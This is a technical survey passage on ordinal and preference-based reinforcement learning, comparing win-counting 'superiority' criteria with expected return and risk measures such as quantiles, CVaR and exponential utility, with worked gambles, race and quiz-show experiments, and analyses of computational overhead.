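Suppose an agent can have 10 for certain or take a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise. The gamble beats the certain 10 in 90% of comparisons, so an agent that maximises superiority takes it. The gamble's mean return is only 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8, compared with 10 for the certain option. The agent would still take the gamble if the loss were a million, because the gamble would still win 90% of comparisons.

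Now suppose the alternative to the certain return of 10 gives 200 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its mean return is 20, and choosing it can leave the agent at most 10 worse off. But it loses 90% of comparisons with the certain option, so the agent rejects it.

The dangerous gamble beats the long shot with probability 0.81. If all three options are available, its superiority is 0.855, compared with 0.5 for the certain 10 and 0.145 for the long shot. This ranking is the reverse of their ranking by mean.

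Decision theorists define attitudes to risk by comparing a gamble's mean with its certainty equivalent, the certain amount that is as good as the gamble. Gilbert and colleagues (2016) explain that a risk-averse agent's certainty equivalent is never higher than the mean. For an agent that counts wins, the dangerous gamble is better than any certain amount below 12 and slightly worse than 12, so its certainty equivalent is in effect 12. This is far above the mean of 0.8, so the agent is risk-seeking in this case. For the long shot, the certainty equivalent is in effect 0, far below the mean of 20, so the same agent is risk-averse.

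In both cases, the agent follows the median. It prefers a gamble to a guaranteed amount if the gamble has a better than even chance of yielding more, regardless of the sizes of the gains and losses. This fits the platform game described earlier, in which an agent that counted wins jumped over a deadly gap because the jump usually succeeded.

The problem comes from counting every win equally rather than from comparing pairs. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a preference margin as the utility someone would trade to get one outcome rather than another. If the margin is the difference in payment, the dangerous gamble scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 110 = −9.2 against the certain 10, and the agent refuses it. The long shot scores 0.1 × 190 − 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the agent accepts it. But calculating this margin requires numerical payments, which ordinal rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

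### Trading deaths for cures

The same arithmetic applies to Zap and colleagues' proposal for stopping cures from offsetting deaths. They propose making death the lowest tier and having the agent avoid that tier completely. Ranking death lowest isn't enough by itself, as shown by the earlier example of a treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills the rest.

An agent that maximises superiority would even choose a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 49% over an alternative that leaves every patient unchanged. A numerical agent that received +1 for a cure and −1 for a death would make the same choice. Few designers would set the penalty for a death that low, but maximising superiority is equivalent to doing so in this comparison.

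Ordinal Q-learning can do even worse, because it compares the tiers at single steps. Suppose a drug makes a patient feel better for 20 months and always kills them in the 21st. Without the drug, the patient stays the same. The probability that a random month on the drug is better than a random month off it is 20/21, or about 0.95. Discounting with γ = 0.9 gives the death less weight and raises the probability to about 0.99. The agent prefers the drug in both cases.

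If the penalty for death is infinite and every option, including no treatment, carries some risk of death, then every expected return is minus infinity and the agent can't choose between them. A finite penalty avoids this, but the designer has to decide how many cures outweigh one death. With +1 for a cure and −1,000 for a death, for example, the agent accepts a treatment if it causes less than one death per 1,000 cures.

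Avoiding the lowest tier completely works if actions have predictable results and at least one of them is safe. When every action carries some risk, the designer needs a rule about probabilities. The agent might first choose the actions with the lowest chance of death and compare their other outcomes only to break ties. The hierarchical version of O-UCB works similarly. That extra rule prevented most of the deaths in its test, since the version that only counted wins caused 80 or more deaths, as did ordinary UCB.

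### A race against the clock

Gilbert and colleagues tested counting wins on a simulated car race. The circuit has six positions and the car has three speeds. At each step, the driver can accelerate, slow down or keep the same speed. The car is more likely to leave the track at higher speeds, and the risk also depends on the action and the difficulty of that part of the circuit. A car that leaves the track is out of the race. Finishing always beats elimination, and a faster finish beats a slower one.

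The researchers trained one agent with SSB Q-learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats. They compared it with three ordinary Q-learning agents, which received a penalty equal to their finishing time if they finished and a fixed penalty if they were eliminated. The fixed penalty was 10 for one agent, 25 for another and 40 for the third. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The last column shows each agent's average penalty if the penalty for elimination is 40, calculated from its elimination rate and finishing time.

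| Agent | Elimination rate | Average finishing time | SSB agent wins | Tie | SSB agent loses | Average penalty, elimination at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB Q-learning | 41% | 5.29 | – | – | – | 19.5 |
| Q-learning, penalty 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 27% | 36% | 21.5 |
| Q-learning, penalty 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 18% | 34% | 17.3 |
| Q-learning, penalty 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 12% | 34% | 17.1 |

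The SSB agent was more likely to win than to lose against each of the others, although its advantage over the fastest was only one percentage point. Gilbert and colleagues emphasise that it did this without anyone choosing a penalty. Its elimination rate and finishing time both fell between those of the agents with penalties of 10 and 25, so an ordinary agent with a penalty in that range, which the researchers didn't test, might have driven much the same way.

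Leaving the track 41% of the time may be reasonable for a racing driver who only wants to win, because elimination and finishing a second behind a rival both count as one lost race. If leaving the track could injure the driver, the two outcomes are no longer similar, and the agents with larger penalties have better policies. The SSB agent cannot account for this difference, because under probabilistic dominance its preferences reflect only that elimination is worse than finishing, not how much worse it is.

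### A television quiz

In another experiment, counting wins made the agent more cautious. Gilbert and colleagues (2015) computed policies for the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, which Gilbert's 2017 thesis describes in detail. A contestant answers up to 15 questions for prizes that rise from €150 to €330,000. Before each question, the contestant can leave with the money won so far. A wrong answer ends the game and costs everything above the last guaranteed amount, which is €1,800 after question 5 and €9,000 after question 10. The contestant also has three lifelines, each usable once, which are to remove two wrong answers, call a friend or ask the audience.

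The researchers used two models of the 2003 Spanish version of the show. In the simpler model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the question number and the lifelines. The table shows when each policy uses its lifelines in this model, and what the contestant takes home if every answer is correct.

| Goal | Lifelines used at questions | Leaves before question | Takes home |
|---|---|---|---|
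| Highest average winnings | 9, 10 and 12 | 13 | €36,000 |
| Most wins in pairwise comparisons | From 4 onwards | 8 or 9, at random | €2,700 or €3,600 |
| Risk-averse SSB utility | 4 and 5 | 12 | €18,000 |
| Best chance of at least €2,700 | 5, 6 and 7 | 8 | €2,700 |

The policy chosen by counting wins is a mixture of three plans. With probability 0.61, the contestant leaves before question 8, and otherwise before question 9. This is even earlier than under the risk-averse policy. Against a rival's €2,700, winning €18,000 counts no more than winning €3,600, so the contestant has little reason to risk a loss for the larger prizes.

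The policy that maximizes average winnings earns an average of €2,387 in the simpler model and €1,717 in the second, which also represents how many of the four answers the contestant thinks could be right. The policy optimized for pairwise wins has a lower average in both models, but it earns more than the first policy in 44% of comparisons in the simpler model and 48% in the second. It earns less in 25% and 30%, respectively, and the rest are ties.

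In the quiz, as in the long shot, the largest prizes are rare and add a lot to the average, but an agent that counts wins mostly ignores them. The worst result in the quiz is going home with nothing, so there is no disaster to avoid. In the race, such an agent accepts a substantial risk of elimination because a faster time wins more often. Neither experiment therefore supports a general claim that pairwise comparison makes an agent safe.

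### Criteria designed for risk

Researchers who want an agent to be careful usually change the way it evaluates the distribution of returns. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, notes that the choice of risk measure can make an agent more conservative, by penalising bad outcomes, or more opportunistic, by emphasising rare good ones. Three common choices are:

- Quantile: the agent maximises a chosen point in the distribution, such as the median or the 5% quantile. Returns fall at or below the 5% quantile about one time in twenty.
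- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR): the agent maximises the average of the worst results, such as the worst 10%. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) defines it as the average of all quantiles up to the chosen level.
- Exponential utility, also known as entropic risk: the agent maximises the generalised mean described earlier, with a negative λ, which gives large losses extra weight.

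The next table applies these criteria to the two gambles. An agent accepts a gamble if its value is above 10.

| Criterion | Dangerous gamble | Long shot | What the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 20 | Long shot |
| Median | 12 | 0 | Dangerous gamble |
| 5% quantile | −100 | 0 | Neither |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −100 | 0 | Neither |
| CVaR, worst 50% | −10.4 | 0 | Neither |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.02 | −18.5 | 5.2 | Neither |
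| Exponential utility, λ = −0.001 | 0.2 | 18.3 | Long shot |

Only the median gives the same choices as superiority. CVaR can never exceed the mean, so no CVaR agent accepts the dangerous gamble. A CVaR agent accepts the long shot only if it averages over at least about the worst 95% of results. An agent with exponential utility accepts the long shot if λ is above about −0.0085. It accepts the dangerous gamble only if it is strongly risk-seeking, with λ above about 0.05.

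Penalising variance is less suitable here because the long shot's large variance comes from a possible gain. One version of the mean-variance criterion subtracts half the variance from the mean. The long shot has a variance of 3,600 and the dangerous gamble has a variance of 1,129, so the long shot scores far lower.

The criteria also differ in how they treat rarer disasters. If the chance of losing 100 falls to 1%, the dangerous gamble's mean rises to 10.88. The 5% quantile is now 12, so an agent that uses it accepts the gamble, and would accept it however large the loss. The worst 10% of results still average only 0.8, so a CVaR agent at that level refuses. With λ = −0.02, the exponential value is about 8, so an agent that uses it also refuses. A designer who uses a quantile therefore has to set it below the probability of any disaster that matters.

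### Risk over many steps

Careful choices at each step don't always add up to a careful plan. Marthe and colleagues' theorem implies that exponential utility is the only one of these three criteria that an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards on undiscounted returns alone. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) describes exponential criteria as preserving dynamic consistency, meaning the agent has no reason to abandon its plan later.

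CVaR lacks this property. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of losing 100 immediately, after which the episode ends. Otherwise, it chooses between the certain 10 and the dangerous gamble. At the start, the worst 10% of results are all losses of 100 whichever option the agent plans to take, so both plans have the same CVaR. If the agent reaches the choice and calculates CVaR again from there, the certain 10 is better.

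One solution is to apply the risk measure at every step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) distinguishes objectives by how they apply the measure to the sequence of rewards, and studies the recursive form for entropic risk. Applying the measure recursively lets the agent work backwards, but the result may not describe the risk of the total return. If the agent takes the dangerous gamble twice, the worst 10% of totals average −99.2, but applying CVaR at each step gives −200, as if both gambles were sure to fail. With exponential utility and no discounting, applying the measure at each step gives the same result as applying it to the total, about −36.9.

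The same paper says that CVaR has become particularly popular because it gives fine control over the bad end of the distribution, although learning with it can be technically difficult. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) addresses this difficulty by using quantiles to help train policies for CVaR.

Quantile methods are less settled. In *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2017) presented an algorithm for finding a policy with the best quantile and tested it on random MDPs and data centre control. More recent work includes *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025). But according to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, most research on quantile methods doesn't examine how much an agent loses while it is learning the transition probabilities.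 If the agent learns in the real world, those losses may include the accidents its designer wanted to prevent.

### Caution without numerical rewards

CVaR and exponential utility require numerical rewards, but quantiles only require outcomes to be ranked, so a designer can use them to make an agent cautious without numerical rewards. Suppose a medical agent ranks cure above no change and no change above death, and compares treatments by the 5% quantile of their final outcomes. It will leave patients unchanged rather than give a treatment that cures 90% of them and kills 10%, but it will give one that cures 99% and kills 1%. The designer can therefore limit the probability of death without specifying how bad death is numerically.

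The limit is crude because the agent treats a 1% risk and a 4% risk alike if the other outcomes are cures. An agent that maximises the probability of staying above the lowest tier would choose the 1% risk. This threshold criterion from the quiz also needs only an ordering of outcomes, but it ignores differences between outcomes above the threshold. The designer could use superiority to choose among actions that are equally safe by this criterion.

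These rules depend on good estimates of rare events. If an agent tries a treatment 300 times without a death, it can be only about 95% confident that the risk is below 1%. Ordinal rewards don't reduce the number of trials needed, so where each failure would kill someone or wreck a machine, the agent needs to learn from a simulator or existing records.

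## The extra computation

Ordinal methods do more computation than expected-return methods, both to choose an action and to learn from the result. The extra computation is modest when the agent compares the actions in one state. When it compares whole policies, the amount of computation depends largely on whether policies are allowed to be random.

### Scoring the actions in one state

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state. With k actions, it finds the highest Q-value in k − 1 comparisons, and it changes one number after each step. Ordinal Q-learning stores n numbers per action, one for each tier, so its table is n times as large and each update changes n numbers. With 10,000 states, 4 actions and 10 tiers, the table has 400,000 entries instead of 40,000.

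Choosing an action takes additional computation. Each win probability is a sum of n terms, one per tier. Each term uses the rival's chance of landing in a lower tier, which the program can read from a running total, so comparing all k actions with one another takes about k²n steps.

Much of this is repetition, because a's own probabilities are the same against every rival. The program can add the distributions of all k actions first. Let T(o) be the sum of their probabilities for tier o, and let L(o) be the sum of T over all lower tiers. Then

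F(a) = (Σₒ pₐ(o) × [L(o) + ½T(o)] − ½) / (k − 1)

The ½ removes a's comparison with itself. The bracket is k times the average rank used earlier to write superiority as an expected utility. It is the same for every action, so the program computes it once.

In the earlier example with three actions, the summed probabilities are 0.7, 1 and 1.3, so the bracketed terms are 0.35, 1.2 and 2.35. For action a, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 2.35 = 1.95. Subtracting ½ and dividing by 2 gives 0.725, as before.

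Adding the distributions takes about kn steps and the weighted sums take another kn. The total still grows only in proportion to kn.

| Actions | Tiers | Q-values to compare | Pair by pair, k²n | Adding first, 2kn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| 17 | 100 | 17 | 28,900 | 3,400 |

The shortcut works only for the average win probability over rivals. Finding an action that beats each rival one on one still requires the separate probabilities.

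### Updating the scores in tree search

Ordinal tree search can save more, because each rollout adds a single result to what the program already knows. For each action and tier, Joppen and Fürnkranz keep a count of the results that fell below that tier. When action a gets a new result, the program raises a's counts for all higher tiers. It then updates a's win probability against each rival b:

new P(a beats b) = (m × old P(a beats b) + w) / (m + 1)

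Here m is the number of earlier results for a, and w is the share of b's results that a's new result beats, plus half the share it ties with. Suppose a has four results and a win probability of 0.6 against b. A fifth result beats 70% of b's results and ties with 10%, so w is 0.75. The new win probability is (4 × 0.6 + 0.75) / 5 = 0.63.

This gives the same answer as recomputing from all the results. The program reads w from the stored counts without any summing, and b's win probability against a is 1 minus the new value. It needs about n steps for the counts and k for the rivals, instead of a multiple of kn. With 5 actions and 100 tiers, that is roughly 105 steps instead of 1,000.

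Keeping an average still takes less computation, since it needs one step however many actions there are. In Joppen and Fürnkranz's experiments, the Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long to calculate as the average, depending on the numbers of actions and possible results. They add in a later version of the paper that this range covers only the update. The ratio for the whole search is much lower and depends mostly on how long the simulator takes. For example, if a search spends 1% of its time updating averages, making those updates 20 times slower lengthens the search by 19%.

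Preference-based tree search has a much larger overhead, since a path of 10 states can branch into a subtree of 1,023.

### Measured times for ordinal Q-learning

Zap and colleagues timed complete training runs. The table gives their average times in seconds, over 10 runs for Q-learning and 5 for the deep version, and adds the ratios.

| Method and task | Episodes | Standard | Ordinal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
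| Q-learning, CartPole | 400 | 2.10 | 4.17 | 1.99 |
| Q-learning, CartPole | 2,000 | 10.07 | 24.86 | 2.47 |
| Q-learning, CartPole | 10,000 | 67.29 | 130.09 | 1.93 |
| Q-learning, CartPole | 50,000 | 354.52 | 667.87 | 1.88 |
| Q-learning, Acrobot | 400 | 35.74 | 52.85 | 1.48 |
| Q-learning, Acrobot | 2,000 | 174.38 | 266.40 | 1.53 |
| Q-learning, Acrobot | 10,000 | 855.15 | 1,258.30 | 1.47 |
| Q-learning, Acrobot | 50,000 | 4,149.78 | 6,178.76 | 1.49 |
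| DQN, CartPole | 160 | 1,520.01 | 2,232.48 | 1.47 |
| DQN, CartPole | 400 | 6,699.69 | 7,001.79 | 1.05 |
| DQN, CartPole | 1,000 | 15,428.41 | 15,526.84 | 1.01 |
| DQN, Acrobot | 160 | 3,659.44 | 7,442.49 | 2.03 |
| DQN, Acrobot | 400 | 9,678.80 | 19,840.88 | 2.05 |
| DQN, Acrobot | 1,000 | 23,310.36 | 47,755.90 | 2.05 |

According to the paper's text, the extra computation for Q-learning on CartPole takes 0.8 to 1.2 times the standard time, bringing the total to 1.8 to 2.2 times. The 2,000-episode run falls outside that range, with a total of almost 2.5 times the standard time.

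Longer episodes may explain the discrepancy, because an agent that balances the pole better takes more steps per episode. Between the runs of 400 and 2,000 episodes, the ordinal agent's average time per episode rose from 10.4 to 12.4 milliseconds, while the ordinary agent's stayed at about 5. By 50,000 episodes, the averages were 13.4 and 7.1. The ordinal agent's scores suggest that it learned to balance the pole sooner, which would produce this pattern. Some of its extra time would then come from longer episodes rather than slower calculations. Times per step would separate the two causes, but Zap and colleagues report only total times.

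They attribute the extra time in Q-learning to calculating superiority, and suggest that the incremental update from tree search could reduce it. The saving would be smaller than in tree search because one step of ordinal Q-learning changes a whole vector instead of adding one result to a count. The program therefore has to recalculate the sum for each pair that includes the changed action. CartPole has only two actions, so there is only one pair to recalculate.

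The deep version may also be slower because it uses a separate network for each action. Acrobot has three actions, and the ordinal agent took twice as long there. But on CartPole, where it used two networks instead of one, it took only 1% longer over 1,000 episodes. Zap and colleagues don't time the networks separately from the superiority calculation, so their figures don't show what causes the difference.

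The overhead was tolerable in one implementation, with two or three actions and probably two tiers, but these results are little evidence about larger problems. With so few numbers to compare, fixed operations such as starting a loop or calling a function can take longer than the arithmetic. A more informative test would run each agent for the same number of steps while varying k and n.

### Finding the best plan in a decision tree

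Choosing among whole policies is hard because there are so many of them. In a decision tree, an agent that maximises expected utility avoids listing them all by working backwards from the leaves, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Gilbert and Spanjaard studied an agent that instead uses an SSB utility to compare complete plans from the root of the tree. Every deterministic plan may lose to some other, so they look for the plan whose strongest rival beats it by the smallest margin.

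They prove that finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard, so a method that always finds it in polynomial time could also be used to solve many problems that have no known polynomial-time method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that make every clause in a list hold. Each clause names three variables and a value for each, and it holds if at least one of the variables has the value named for it.

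Gilbert and Spanjaard turn any such puzzle into a decision tree. At the root, the agent can enter a lottery that picks one variable at random, and the agent then sets that variable to true or false. That choice leads randomly to one of the clauses it satisfies or to a filler outcome. A deterministic plan that enters the lottery fixes a value for every variable, and it can reach only the clauses that those values satisfy.

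The root also has one challenger for each clause. A challenger beats the filler and every clause except its own by a margin of 1. Its own clause beats it by a margin equal to the number of variables times the number of clauses, which is 12 for 4 variables and 3 clauses. In that case, a plan that can reach the challenger's clause does so with probability at least 1/12, so its average margin over the challenger is at least 12 × 1/12 − 11/12 = 1/12. A plan that never reaches the clause loses to the challenger by 1.

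All the plans that enter the lottery tie. If the puzzle has a solution, the best plans are therefore the ones that solve it, so we can tell whether the puzzle has a solution by checking whether the plan found reaches every clause. A second version of the proof uses probabilistic dominance and replaces the clauses and challengers with lotteries over numbers, so the problem remains hard for an agent that only counts wins.

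Finding the best randomised plan takes only polynomial time. Gilbert and Spanjaard write the problem as a linear program, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The program has two variables for each node of the tree:

- The first is the probability that the plan reaches the node. A decision node can divide its probability among its branches in any way, while a chance node divides it in fixed proportions.
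- The second is the most that a rival could gain from that node onwards. At a leaf, this is the average margin of the leaf's outcome over the plan's outcomes. At a chance node it is the average over the branches, and at a decision node it is at least the value of the best branch.

The program minimises the rival's value at the root. All the constraints are linear because the plan may use any probabilities. If every choice must have probability 0 or 1, the hardness result applies again.

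A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. Gilbert and Spanjaard solved random binary trees with probabilistic dominance on a 2.4 GHz computer. Averaged over 50 trees, the time was 2.8 seconds at depth 10 and 73.7 seconds at depth 12. The deeper trees have four times as many leaves (4,096 instead of 1,024), but the program compares each leaf with every other, so the number of comparisons rises about sixteenfold, from 1 million to 17 million. With only a few reward tiers, a program could avoid most of this work by adding up the probabilities of all leaves in the same tier before comparing the tiers.

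Weighted expected utility, which scores each plan by the ratio of the average of u to the average of w, takes much less computation. Some deterministic plan always has the highest score. One method starts with a guess λ for the best ratio and works backwards through the tree to find the best plan for the utility u − λw. It uses that plan's ratio as the next guess and stops when the ratio no longer rises. For trees of depth 20, with 349,525 decision nodes, this method took an average of 0.9 seconds and fewer than four passes. A second method, which is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, took 3.6 seconds. In the larger model of the television quiz, with about 80 million nodes, the two methods took 73 and 104 seconds respectively.

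An agent can therefore give up the optimality principle without making planning slow. Planning takes much more computation when plans have no separate scores and the agent has to compare them with one another.

### Linear programs for Markov decision contests

Colaço Carr and colleagues extend the linear-programming approach to problems that never end. If the contest meets the unichain condition, a linear program with |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints finds an optimal policy, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, this is 501 variables and 901 constraints. A standard program for the game would need a probability for each of the 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

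Describing a policy by its occupancy measure reduces the computation. The measure consists of 400 shares, one for each state-action pair, and must satisfy 100 equations that make the flow into each state equal the flow out. Finding the strongest rival to a fixed policy is then a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual here replaces the rival's 400 shares with 101 variables, one for each state and one for the policy's worst margin. Colaço Carr and colleagues add the policy's own 400 shares to these variables and maximise the worst margin.

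The linear program for an ordinary average-reward MDP of this size has 400 variables and 501 constraints, so the contest's program isn't much larger by this count. But a contest can need a preference margin for each of the 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations of state-action pairs, while an MDP needs only 400 rewards. With 10,000 states, there are 1.6 billion combinations. Colaço Carr and colleagues don't report running times for the program, and they consider exact methods unsuitable for large environments.

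### Storing policies

The double oracle method, which adds one best response at a time to a set of policies, avoids solving the whole game at once. It must store every policy it adds and needs the margin between each pair. After 1,000 rounds, a problem with 10,000 states requires up to 10 million stored actions and about 500,000 margins. If the policies depend on the time step, each takes more space.

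The number of rounds is hard to predict. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a paper on a program for the board game Diplomacy, notes that the equilibrium often needs only a small subset of the actions in practice but may need a large share of them in the worst case.

Double oracle can also store far more policies than the solution uses. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of states grows in proportion to k and an equilibrium needs only two policies per player. With the worst starting policies and the worst choices among ties, double oracle takes at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds, which is over a million for k = 21. The result doesn't directly apply to the method of Gilbert and colleagues, because each player's moves in these games affect what happens to the other, while the policies they compare run in separate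 copies of an MDP.

Gilbert and colleagues' later learning algorithm, SSB Q-learning, needs much less memory. It stores an ordinary table of Q-values and one frequency for each final state, however many policies it has tried. Hedged Policy Iteration, which gradually shifts probability towards better actions, also avoids storing a list of policies. In the 100-state example, its tabular version stores 400 action probabilities, 400 Q-values and the 400 entries of the average occupancy measure.

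### Comparing samples in Hedged Policy Iteration

The deep version of Hedged Policy Iteration requires a different kind of extra computation. To calculate the reward for a state-action pair, the algorithm as written averages that pair's preference margin over every pair in the current batch. Each update in Colaço Carr and colleagues' experiments used 2,048 environment steps, so comparing all pairs would take about 4.2 million comparisons. A run of a million steps has about 490 updates, so the total would be roughly 2 billion comparisons. PPO uses one reward per step, or a million in all.

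In practice, they compared each new pair with a smaller sample. In the 11 standard tasks, this sample was a queue of 100 earlier pairs plus 100 pairs from the first policy. They added the pairs from the first policy because learning collapsed on easy tasks, where a nearly optimal policy could hardly ever beat its equally good predecessors. Using these 200 pairs takes 409,600 comparisons per update, about a tenth of the full number. For the two tasks with cycles, they reduced the queue to 10 pairs.

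Smaller samples make the reward noisier. A win probability near one half has a standard error of about 0.05 when estimated from 100 independent comparisons and about 0.16 when estimated from 10.

Some margins don't require pairwise comparisons. If the margin is a difference in rewards, the program can subtract the batch's average reward from each reward. If it compares tiers, the program can count how often each tier occurs and calculate the ranks from those counts. For the walking robot with a cycle among height, speed and stability, the program needs only three counts. The program has to make every comparison when the margin has no such structure, for instance when a neural network has to examine both pairs to predict which one a user would prefer.

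Recovering the average policy also takes extra computation. For the two tasks with cycles, Colaço Carr and colleagues stored one trajectory from each update, about 490 in total, and trained the final policy on them for 20 passes.

They measured learning efficiency by environment steps and don't report running times, so the total overhead compared with PPO is unknown. They say evaluation took significantly more computation with cyclic preferences. Every 200,000 steps, they sampled 100 trajectories from the policy and trained a new PPO rival against them, rather than just averaging returns. A run of a million steps therefore required training five additional agents to measure progress.
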